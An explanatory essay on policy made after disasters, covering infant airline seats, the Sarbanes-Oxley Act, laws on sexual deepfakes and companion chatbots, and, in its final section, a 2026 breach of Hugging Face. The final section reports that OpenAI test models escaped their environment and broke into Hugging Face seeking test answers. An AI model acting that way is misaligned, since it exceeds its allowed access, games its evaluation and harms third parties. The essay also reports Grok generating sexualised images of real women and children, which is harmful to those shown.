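In July 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight and disabled the aircraft's controls. The pilots steered with the remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where 111 of the 296 people aboard died. Four young children were travelling on their parents' laps, which American rules allow until the age of two. Parents lost hold of two of them in the crash. A passenger went back into the burning cabin and rescued one, but the other died from the smoke. The NTSB concluded that a proper child seat would have prevented the death, and it urged the FAA to require them. Jan Brown-Lohr, a flight attendant on the flight, joined the campaign and is among the witnesses in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1309, Child Safety Restraint Systems Requirement on Commercial Aircraft* (1996).

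The FAA agreed that infants are safer in their own seats but refused to require them. A couple with a baby would have to buy three tickets instead of two, and some families would drive instead, which is more dangerous. In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) worked out how many families would have to switch to driving before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented.

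They began with the lives that seats would save. Infants made about 6.5 million boardings a year, and the death rate for all passengers was 27.7 per 100 million boardings. About 30 percent of deaths happened in crashes that somebody survived, where a seat might help. In those crashes, they assumed that an infant in a seat had half the average passenger's risk of dying, and an infant on a lap had 1.25 times the average:

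6.5 million × (27.7 / 100 million) × 0.30 × (1.25 − 0.50) ≈ 0.405 lives a year

They then estimated the deaths on the road, assuming 300 miles of driving for each lost boarding and the average rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. They raised this rate by half because a family car carries more people than average. They also multiplied it by 0.294, because the drivers would mostly be sober parents of about 30 who often used safer highways. If every family switched, the result would be:

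6.5 million × 300 × (1.5 / 100 million) × 1.5 × 0.294 ≈ 12.9 deaths a year

These families would no longer face the risk of flying. For an average party of three, this would avoid about 5.4 deaths a year, which leaves a net increase of 7.5. The rule therefore breaks even when the share of families switching is:

0.405 / 7.5 = 5.4 percent

Above that share, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents. The threshold rises to about 13 percent if each lost boarding adds only 200 miles of driving, and falls to about 1 percent if parents drive no more safely than anyone else. Newman and colleagues thought the threshold was unlikely to exceed 15 percent.

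Nobody has measured how many families would switch to driving. In its 2011 analysis, the FAA assumed that about 14 percent would, and calculated that the rule would cause 72 road deaths in ten years and save at most one infant. It adjusted for the parents' driving with the wrong factor, 0.53, which Newman and colleagues had quoted for rural interstates. Their factors for age and sobriety multiply to 0.42, which would reduce the road deaths to about 57, still far more than one. Flying had also become so much safer by then that seats could save very few infants. At a rate of 2 deaths per 100 million boardings, the share of families that would have to switch for the rule to cause more deaths than it prevents falls well below 1 percent, even allowing for safer roads.

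In its 2004 analysis, the NTSB called the argument about families switching from flying to driving flawed. Its staff pointed out that flying fell sharply after September 11, yet deaths of children under five in road vehicles fell from 539 in 2000 to 472 in 2002. This doesn't refute Newman and colleagues, because if 10 percent of families switched, their method gives a net increase of about one death every three years, too small to detect among some 500 child deaths a year. Their calculation also includes parents' deaths, which the NTSB's figures leave out.

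The NTSB's staff also argued from fairness. They said that nobody would excuse passengers over 80 from wearing seat belts just because few of them die in crashes, and that passengers must stow a bag that weighs as much as a baby. But people over 80 already pay for a seat, so requiring a belt doesn't make them drive instead. The FAA's answer did not persuade the NTSB's board, and in 2004 the NTSB classed it as "Open—Unacceptable Response".

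The rule would be hard to justify even if no family switched from flying to driving. At $200 for each infant's round trip, it would cost about $1.3 billion per life saved. In an editorial published with the study, Bishai (2003) weighed identifiable tragedies in the air against a larger number of predictable car crashes. Investigators examined the death of the child at Sioux City, but nobody would connect a family's death on a highway with the price of an airline ticket. The FAA was probably right to refuse the rule, even though the NTSB was right that a child seat would have saved that child.

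Letting parents reserve an empty seat beside them for free, when one was available, could provide some of the protection for less money. The FAA found in 1995 that this would work far better than making every family buy a seat. American aircraft were 73 percent full in 2003, so many families could have had a free seat, though by 2011 they were 83 percent full. AeroSafety World (2011) reports that both sides at an NTSB forum in December 2010 mostly kept their positions on compulsory seats, but agreed that airlines should encourage parents to use them voluntarily.

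## Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The FAA spent years estimating the cost of compulsory infant seats before it refused to require them. Congress worked much faster on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed how American companies prepare and check their accounts. Congress passed the final bill a month after a scandal revived it.

### Two bankruptcies

Enron, a Houston energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships run by its own chief financial officer. In autumn 2001 it admitted overstating several years of profits, and it went bankrupt that December. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for checking its accounts and $27 million for other services. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, disclosed that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, which made its profits look much larger.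 WorldCom's bankruptcy on 21 July was the largest in American history up to then.

Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, traces the law's progress between the bankruptcies of Enron and WorldCom. On 24 April 2002 the House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill from the Republican Michael Oxley by 334 votes to 90, after one day of debate. Paul Sarbanes, the Democrat who chaired the Senate banking committee, wanted a stricter law and spent months winning over enough Republicans. His committee approved a bill by 17 votes to 4, but the Senate's leader hoped at best for a full vote after the August recess. By early June the press was reporting that enthusiasm had faded.

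The WorldCom scandal revived Sarbanes's bill, which the Senate passed by 97 votes to 0 on 15 July after a week of debate. Negotiators from the two chambers accepted it almost unchanged. On 25 July the final version passed the House by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, and President Bush signed it five days later. Share prices had fallen by more than a third in a year, and elections were due in November. Corporate scandals made up 77 percent of the business stories on the main evening news programmes from January to July, compared with 11 percent a year earlier.

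### What the Act requires

Before 2002, auditors largely regulated themselves. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit publicly traded companies. At most two of its five members may be accountants. The board charges fees to companies and audit firms, so it doesn't depend on Congress for money.

The Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that its reports are accurate, and they can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false one. To keep auditors independent, it bars them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, since an auditor might overlook false accounts to keep a consulting contract. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. A committee made up entirely of independent directors,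 rather than the company's managers, must hire the auditor.

The most disputed provision, section 404, concerns internal controls, which are procedures that catch errors and theft, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. Managers must report each year on whether the controls work, and the outside auditor must then test them and give its own opinion. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, point out that companies had been legally required to keep adequate controls since 1977. Section 404 lets a company keep weak controls as long as it discloses them, and relies on investors to react. Share prices fell by about 1 percent on such news in one study, but in another, nearly a third of the companies that reported a serious weakness still had it three years later.

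The new audit regulator addressed a real failure, because Andersen had approved false accounts at both companies. The rule requiring independent audit committees had less to do with what went wrong, since Enron's committee already consisted of outside directors and a retired accounting professor chaired it.

### Were the provisions quack remedies?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that reformers used the crisis to pass ideas they had held for years, much as Kefauver's supporters had in 1962. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tried to ban auditors from consulting for the companies they audited. The accounting industry rallied Congress against the plan, and he settled for a partial ban. Two years later Senate Democrats relied heavily on Levitt and his former chief accountant for advice, and the wider ban became law.

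Another provision, a ban on company loans to executives, got almost no scrutiny. A former SEC chairman had suggested that companies should disclose these loans and let shareholders vote on the largest. Sarbanes asked six other witnesses about this, and only one wanted a ban, so his bill required disclosure. Then Bush, in a speech on Wall Street, called on companies to stop making the loans. Three days later the Senate added a complete ban to the bill without debate or a recorded vote.

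Romano's more serious charge is that Congress ignored research showing that the provisions wouldn't work. Of 25 studies on consulting by auditors, 19 found that it did not harm audit quality at the large firms Congress was worried about, and a few found that it helped. A panel set up at Levitt's request had examined 126 audits, including 37 where the auditor also did other work for the client, and found none that the other work had harmed. The SEC replied at the time that studies "cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear". Of 16 studies on audit committees, ten found no benefit from making every member independent, one gave mixed results and five found a benefit. Romano set aside three of those five as badly designed.

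In their reply, *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, Spence and Prentice (2007) reviewed the research again and concluded that it supported Congress's choices much better than Romano had allowed. Romano suggests that the few favourable results on audit committees could be luck, because when there is no effect, about one study in 20 will still find one. Five of the 16 studies were favourable, and if the studies were independent, the chance of luck producing at least that many is less than 1 in 1,000. But if Romano was right to exclude three studies, only two of the remaining 13 were favourable, and luck would produce at least that many about 14 percent of the time. The answer therefore depends largely on whether those three studies should be counted. A study that finds no effect may also have been too small to detect one.

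Later evidence partly supports each side. Coates and Srinivasan found that most research links more independent audit committees with better accounts, though this may be because well-run companies choose such committees. They agree with Romano that there is little evidence that auditors' consulting work does harm. They add that the ban has made the question harder to study, because few auditors now do such work for the companies they audit. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, accepts that the Act was unevenly drafted but judges that it had improved the way companies were run.

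### What section 404 cost

Before section 404 took effect, the SEC estimated that the managers' report it required would cost the average company $91,000. The estimate excluded auditors' fees, which the SEC openly said it lacked the information to estimate. In 2007 a witness told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by a factor of 48, and The American Spectator's *Time to Reform Sarbanes-Oxley* quotes critics who took the figure as proof that the SEC did not understand its own rule. The figures that people compare with the estimate, all taken here from Coates and Srinivasan, cover different things at different companies.

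| Figure | Companies covered | Work counted | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC forecast | All | Managers' report only | $91,000 |
| First year | The 1,000 largest | All | $5.9 million |
| About 2008 | Those in an SEC survey | All | $1.2 million |
| 2012 | Those worth under $10 billion | Auditor's test only | $350,000 |

Costs fell quickly as companies and auditors learned what to do, and fell again after the PCAOB simplified the auditor's test in 2007. Still, the SEC had adopted the rule without estimating the auditors' fees, although many commenters on the proposal had warned that the fees might be substantial.

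The burden was much heavier for small companies relative to their size. Romano cites a survey in which companies with annual revenue above $5 billion expected to spend an average of $2.9 million on outside help with section 404, while those with revenue below $25 million expected to spend $222,200. As a share of those revenue limits, the small companies' spending was about 15 times as large, although only ten of them answered. In 2010 the economist Peter Iliev provided better evidence by comparing companies just above and just below $75 million in market value, the point at which the auditor's test became compulsory. He found that the test raised audit fees by 86 percent, or about $528,000 for a company worth $135 million.

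Some critics also blamed the Act for driving companies off the stock market. More companies did leave after 2002, especially small ones. But most of those that went private were below the $75 million limit and never had to pay for the auditor's test, though they couldn't have known the SEC would keep postponing it for them. Britain had a similar trend without the Act. Fewer foreign companies listed in New York, but those that did were larger.

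### Why the net effect is unknown

Company accounts became more reliable after 2002. By one count, auditors uncovered 6 percent of detected frauds before the Act and 24 percent afterwards. The share of companies whose auditors found their controls inadequate fell from 16.9 percent in 2005 to 2.4 percent in 2010. That decline may overstate the improvement, because another study found that only about a third of companies that later had to make a serious correction to their accounts had reported a weakness beforehand.

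Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that nobody could yet say whether the Act had done more good than harm. The Act applied to every large company at once, so there were no similar companies outside it to compare. Stock exchanges also tightened their own rules in the same period, prosecutors became more active and investors grew more suspicious, so accounts would probably have improved somewhat without it. Iliev's method avoids this problem. He found more cautious accounting and higher fees at companies just above the $75 million limit, but his results may not hold for a company a thousand times larger.

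Other researchers studied share prices, reasoning that prices should rise if investors expect a law to help them. One study found that prices fell as the Act moved through Congress, while three found that they rose. The studies used different dates and differed in which events they treated as making the law more likely to pass. News about a possible war in Iraq was also moving prices on some of the same days.

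The benefits are hard to measure mainly because nobody knows how much fraud goes undetected. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2013 that 15 percent of large companies commit fraud in any given year, and that a fraud destroys at least 22 percent of a company's value. On those figures, the expected loss is:

0.15 × 0.22 ≈ 3 percent of the value of all companies

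Coates and Srinivasan put investors' losses from fraud at more than $500 billion, so preventing 1 percent of fraud would save investors about $5 billion. The average cost in the SEC survey implies that section 404 cost companies between $3.5 billion and $7 billion a year in about 2008. If the losses recur every year, section 404 would pay for itself by preventing about 1 percent of fraud. If a typical fraud lasts several years, or if some of the loss is a gain to people who sold their shares in time, it might have to prevent several percent. Either effect would be too small for the existing studies to detect, so they cannot show whether the Act was an overcorrection.

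Regulators can get better evidence by changing a rule for only some companies, as the SEC did in 2005. It suspended some limits on short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) for every third company on a list of 3,000, so researchers could compare those companies with the rest. If Congress had introduced section 404 in the same way, its effects on large companies would be much clearer.

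### Should crisis laws expire?

Romano uses the Act to argue that Congress makes poor decisions about financial markets in a crisis, when it has little time and its members are afraid to object, and that the resulting laws are hard to change. She therefore recommends that emergency laws include a sunset clause or a similar requirement, so that Congress has to review them in calmer conditions.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in a 2012 article on the financial reforms that followed the 2008 crash. He argues that conditions are never neutral. Banks and accounting firms have enough at stake in financial rules to lobby constantly, while millions of investors each have too little at stake to organise. In normal times the industry can block almost any reform. A crisis briefly makes the public angry enough to overcome the industry, which then works to weaken whatever passed. Sunset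 clauses would make that easier by forcing reformers to win again after the public had lost interest.

Romano's own history supports Coffee on this point. The accounting industry defeated Levitt's full ban in 2000, when there was plenty of time to deliberate, and Sarbanes's bill was stuck until WorldCom. A trade newspaper reported that the industry's lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit". But the industry's self-interest didn't make it wrong to oppose the consulting ban, for which the evidence was weakest.

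Much of the dispute is about whether a law's supporters or its opponents must win a vote in Congress. Without a sunset clause, people harmed by a bad law must persuade Congress to repeal it. A sunset clause removes that burden, but it also lets a lobby end a good law just by blocking its renewal. To decide between Romano and Coffee, researchers would need to compare many crisis laws with laws passed in quiet times, and check whether later changes removed the provisions that had worked badly or the ones that powerful groups disliked.

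The loosening of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives some support to each of them. The PCAOB's simpler test of 2007 cut costs by a quarter or more while keeping the requirement. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies worth less than $75 million from the auditor's test. The evidence supported this exemption. Iliev had found that small companies' share prices rose when the SEC postponed the test, which suggests that their investors thought it cost more than it was worth. Both corrections happened even though the law had no sunset clause, so it was less rigid than Romano feared.

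The exemption Congress passed in 2012 looks more like what Coffee predicted. It gave most newly listed companies, including some with revenue of several hundred million dollars, up to five years before they needed the auditor's test. Supporters said the Act was discouraging companies from going public. But the number of small companies going public had already collapsed in 2001, and it did not recover after the earlier exemptions. The consulting ban remains in force despite the weak evidence for it, a kind of mistake that Romano's compulsory review is meant to catch.

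In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The proposal was dropped in the Senate, so the board survived. If the board had been subject to a sunset clause, its opponents would have needed only to block a renewal, which 41 of the 100 senators can usually do.

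## Deaths linked to chatbots, sexual deepfakes, and the laws that followed

Since 2025, scandals involving artificial intelligence have led to two groups of laws. One restricts sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown, and the other restricts chatbots that act as friends or partners. A fake nude of a real person is plainly harmful, and the picture itself is evidence of what happened. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, so the laws on chatbots rest on weaker evidence.

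### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a student at a Texas high school used AI to turn ordinary photographs of girls he knew into fake nudes and spread them on Snapchat. One of the girls, Elliston Berry, was 14. Her family could not get the pictures removed for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz sponsored a bill, which the House passed in April 2025 by 409 votes to 2, a margin similar to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's.

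Berry's case was fairly typical. The child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in 17 said that someone had made such an image of them, and one in eight knew somebody it had happened to. A rule that would have helped Berry would help many others.

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18. The Act punishes publishing and threats to publish, but not making an image and keeping it.

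Many states already had laws against sharing real intimate images, so the larger change was to require websites and apps that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section deals separately with forgeries, so a court could decide that platforms need not remove fakes. The Act's definitions suggest otherwise, since they describe a forgery as one type of intimate depiction.

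Critics worry more that platforms will remove too much. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088, but it is not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith. A cautious company will therefore delete whatever anyone complains about, much as cautious drug reviewers delay approvals. Critics also object that the person who posted the picture has no way to challenge its removal. Nobody has yet published a count of wrongful removals under the Act.

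The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began enforcing the removal duty in May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. It also warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. The FTC said these companies appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. But this duty suits a social network better than a nudify tool. A woman can't ask a company to remove a picture she doesn't know exists, and by the time she finds out, the user may have sent it to people she knows.

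### Grok and the European ban

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children so they appeared in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women.

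Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result to the 4.6 million that Grok made in 11 days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed a separate set of more than 20,000 images. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the detection company Copyleaks watched a stream of Grok's images on 31 December.

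| Count | What it included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3 million in 11 days, or 190 a minute |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53 percent of images |
| Copyleaks | Sexualised images made without consent | About one a minute in the stream it watched |

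These figures differ mainly because the two groups used different definitions. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the Center counted people in underwear or swimwear, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that it did not check whether they had consented. Copyleaks tried to count only images made without consent. It also saw only part of what Grok produced, and called its own estimate conservative. Random error explains little of the difference. In a sample of 20,000, it would move the Center's 65 percent by less than one percentage point. It matters more for the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, which rests on about 100 pictures in the sample and could be off by a fifth by chance.

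X restricted the feature on 14 January, though Grok's separate app reportedly kept generating undressed images of people. By then the outcry had opened a policy window in Brussels, where lawmakers were already negotiating changes to the EU's AI Act, mainly to simplify it and postpone some duties. In May they agreed to add a ban on nudification apps, a decision that Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* links to the anger over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

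The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans companies from offering systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also bans them from offering a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters and a way to correct misuse, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome." Users break the law only if they deliberately make the images. A separate part of the ban covers child sexual abuse material.

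The EU's ban on intimate images is narrow. It excludes cartoons, invented people, some medical uses, and pictures that neither reveal intimate parts nor show sexually explicit activity. It therefore does not cover an ordinary bikini picture of an adult, even if the woman never agreed to it. The American Act generally does not cover such a picture either, because it is limited to nudity and sexual acts or close equivalents. The published counts do not separate nudes from swimwear, but many of the requests in the news were for bikinis, so the scandal that prompted the European ban probably consisted largely of images the ban still allows.

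The ban therefore does little about much of what Grok did, but it deals better with the more common and more serious abuse. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem on X goes far beyond Grok, and quotes a post inviting users to see "your neighbor or a girl you know without clothes". Tools that offer this serve people like the boy in Texas. Lawmakers used a scandal about a famous chatbot to ban obscure websites that make fully nude images of ordinary people, who are the typical victims. It is unusual for a rule to reach beyond the case that prompted it in this way.

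Minnesota also passed a law against nudification, and Grok's maker, xAI, sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026) is a critic of such apps and of xAI, but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly violates the right to free speech. The European text has pages of exclusions, partly to avoid that problem, but companies still have to guess which safeguards count as reasonable. The European Commission's draft guidelines on this are open for comment until January 2027.

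The first evidence on the ban's effect is discouraging. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Most appeared to rely on users ticking a box to say they had consent. When Indicator, the publication behind the analysis, uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites, none rejected it for its content, and six produced a nude for free. This doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, which protects only real people, but it gives little reason to think they could tell a real person from an AI-generated one.

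The ban's effect will depend on enforcement. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but a fine has little effect on an anonymous operator nobody can find. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper system for enforcing the ban. The European Commission has also turned to companies it can reach. On the first day, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. If visits fall sharply from their October level over the next year in the EU but not elsewhere, that would be reasonable evidence that the ban works.

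### The deaths and the lawsuits

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, arguing that it had built a product that drew children into emotional and sexual relationships and had failed to protect her son when he wrote about suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

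Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. In November 2025, other families and users filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI. Four of these concerned suicides, three of them by adults.

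On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. A person in serious distress may talk to a chatbot for hours, so the safeguards could be weakest for some of the people who most needed them.

### What the chatbot laws require

Garcia campaigned for California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. Unlike Megan's Law, it does not carry a victim's name. Since January 2026, it has applied to companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes customer service bots and most video game characters.

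An operator must have a procedure to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If users could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person, it has to tell them that it is software. When the operator knows a user is under 18, it must also remind them of this and suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

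Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He thought the bill could end up banning children from using any companion chatbots.

The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced later that month, proposes such a ban. In its original form, it would bar AI companions for anyone under 18 and require every chatbot user to prove their age with more than a stated date of birth. Chatbots would have to say they are not human at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes. A company could pay up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages suicide or draws minors into sexual conversations. The bill is still a proposal. Europe has a much milder rule. Since August 2026, it has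 required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Companies have gone further than most of these laws require. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to apply stricter settings to those who seemed to be minors.

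### How common is the harm?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

This figure measures how often people bring such thoughts to a chatbot, not how often a chatbot causes them. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. It said that a new model behaved as it should in 91 percent of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 percent for the earlier one. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9 percent can't be applied to the 1.2 million.

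A few dozen suicides cited in lawsuits, however disturbing, can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were like everyone else and the chatbot had no effect on them, about 72,000 of them would still die this way every year, and many would leave behind conversations with it. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by just 1 percent, about 720 more people would die each year, too few to detect in national statistics. If it lowered the risk by 1 percent, about 720 fewer would die, but the people it saved would not appear in lawsuits.

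### Loneliness and companion use

Loneliness is far more common than suicide, so researchers can measure it more easily. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in November 2026, found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93 percent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship.

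Lonely people have more reason to seek an AI companion, so users could be lonelier than non-users even if companions do not cause loneliness. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others use a companion. Of the 300 users, 100 (33 percent) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14 percent), although the companions have had no effect. Even if the companions then relieved the loneliness of 20 users, 27 percent of users would still be lonely, nearly twice the share among non-users. Something else, such as bullying or a move to a new town, could also lead a person both to feel lonely and to use a chatbot.

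Experiments can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to different conditions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. But a brief improvement in mood doesn't show how using a companion affects someone's friendships over a year.

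*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a longer experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how much to use it, so this is a correlation like Gallup's. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

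The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that Michael Heinz and colleagues trained to give therapy. In a trial reported in 2025, they randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to use it for four weeks or to wait. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 percent among the depressed participants who used it, considerably more than in the waiting group. Some of the gain may have come from participants expecting to be helped. Staff also monitored the messages for danger, which most companion services don't do.

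None of these experiments can settle the question the lawsuits raise. Their participants were adults, while most of the new restrictions concern minors. The experiments were also far too small. The two four-week studies add up to about 90 person-years of observation, in which fewer than 0.01 suicides would be expected at the ordinary rate.

### Do the chatbot laws help?

Supporters of these laws don't need to prove that chatbots raise the overall suicide rate. The lawsuits and OpenAI's own admission point to a specific defect in which a system built to be agreeable may go along with a person in crisis when it should interrupt. A company can correct such a defect for millions of users at once. Requiring a procedure for suicidal conversations is a small burden compared with the loss of a life, and everyone can keep using the chatbot. Minors are also less able to judge a product that imitates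 affection, and their parents often don't know about the conversations. Waiting for statistical proof could take years, because even a serious effect would be hard to detect.

But many people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody, and some may find it easier to tell a machine. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3 percent said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The figure can't be applied to everyone, because it comes from existing users describing their own experience, but a ban would remove this kind of benefit. A teenager shut out of a large service might also turn to a smaller one with no safeguards, much as some frightened air travellers turned to the roads. And a company that fears lawsuits may program its chatbot to give a helpline number and end the conversation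 as soon as a user mentions despair.

These objections are much stronger against the GUARD Act than against SB 243. A ban for minors saves lives only if companions cause more suicides among minors than they prevent, and nobody knows whether they do. The ban also would not have protected the three adults in the lawsuits of November 2025, yet the Act would require every adult user to prove their age. SB 243's rules on suicidal conversations protect adults too, and they still allow the helpful uses.

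Even so, some of SB 243's most specific duties, such as reminders and referrals, may achieve little. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Character.AI already displayed a message above Setzer's chats saying that everything its characters said was made up. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly referred Raine to sources of help. The two best-known cases therefore already involved some form of reminder or referral. The broader duty to prevent harmful content fits the alleged failures better, but it is harder to define and check.

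Nobody has yet measured whether SB 243 or the companies' restrictions have reduced self-harm, or whether they have cut young people off from help. The reports due from July 2027 will show how often chatbots refer users to a crisis service, but not how many of those users call it or what happens to them. Companies could learn more by randomly assigning users to different safeguards and following up with those who consent.

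## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the bills that followed

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. Nobody disputes the cause of this accident, the best-known AI accident of the year, whereas the hardest question in the lawsuits over suicides is whether a chatbot caused the death. But people disagree about what kind of failure the breach was, and therefore about what a law should fix.

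### From the breach to the Senate hearing

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose AI was responsible. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities.

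OpenAI gave a fuller account in August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of its teams had noticed unauthorised behaviour by its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May behaviour was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI detected the later activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Warnings had also failed to reach the right people before Three Mile Island and the TWA crash of 1974, but in this case the people who had the warning and those who needed it worked at the same company.

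Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, asked for far more information "so we can learn from it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told him to preserve the evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*).

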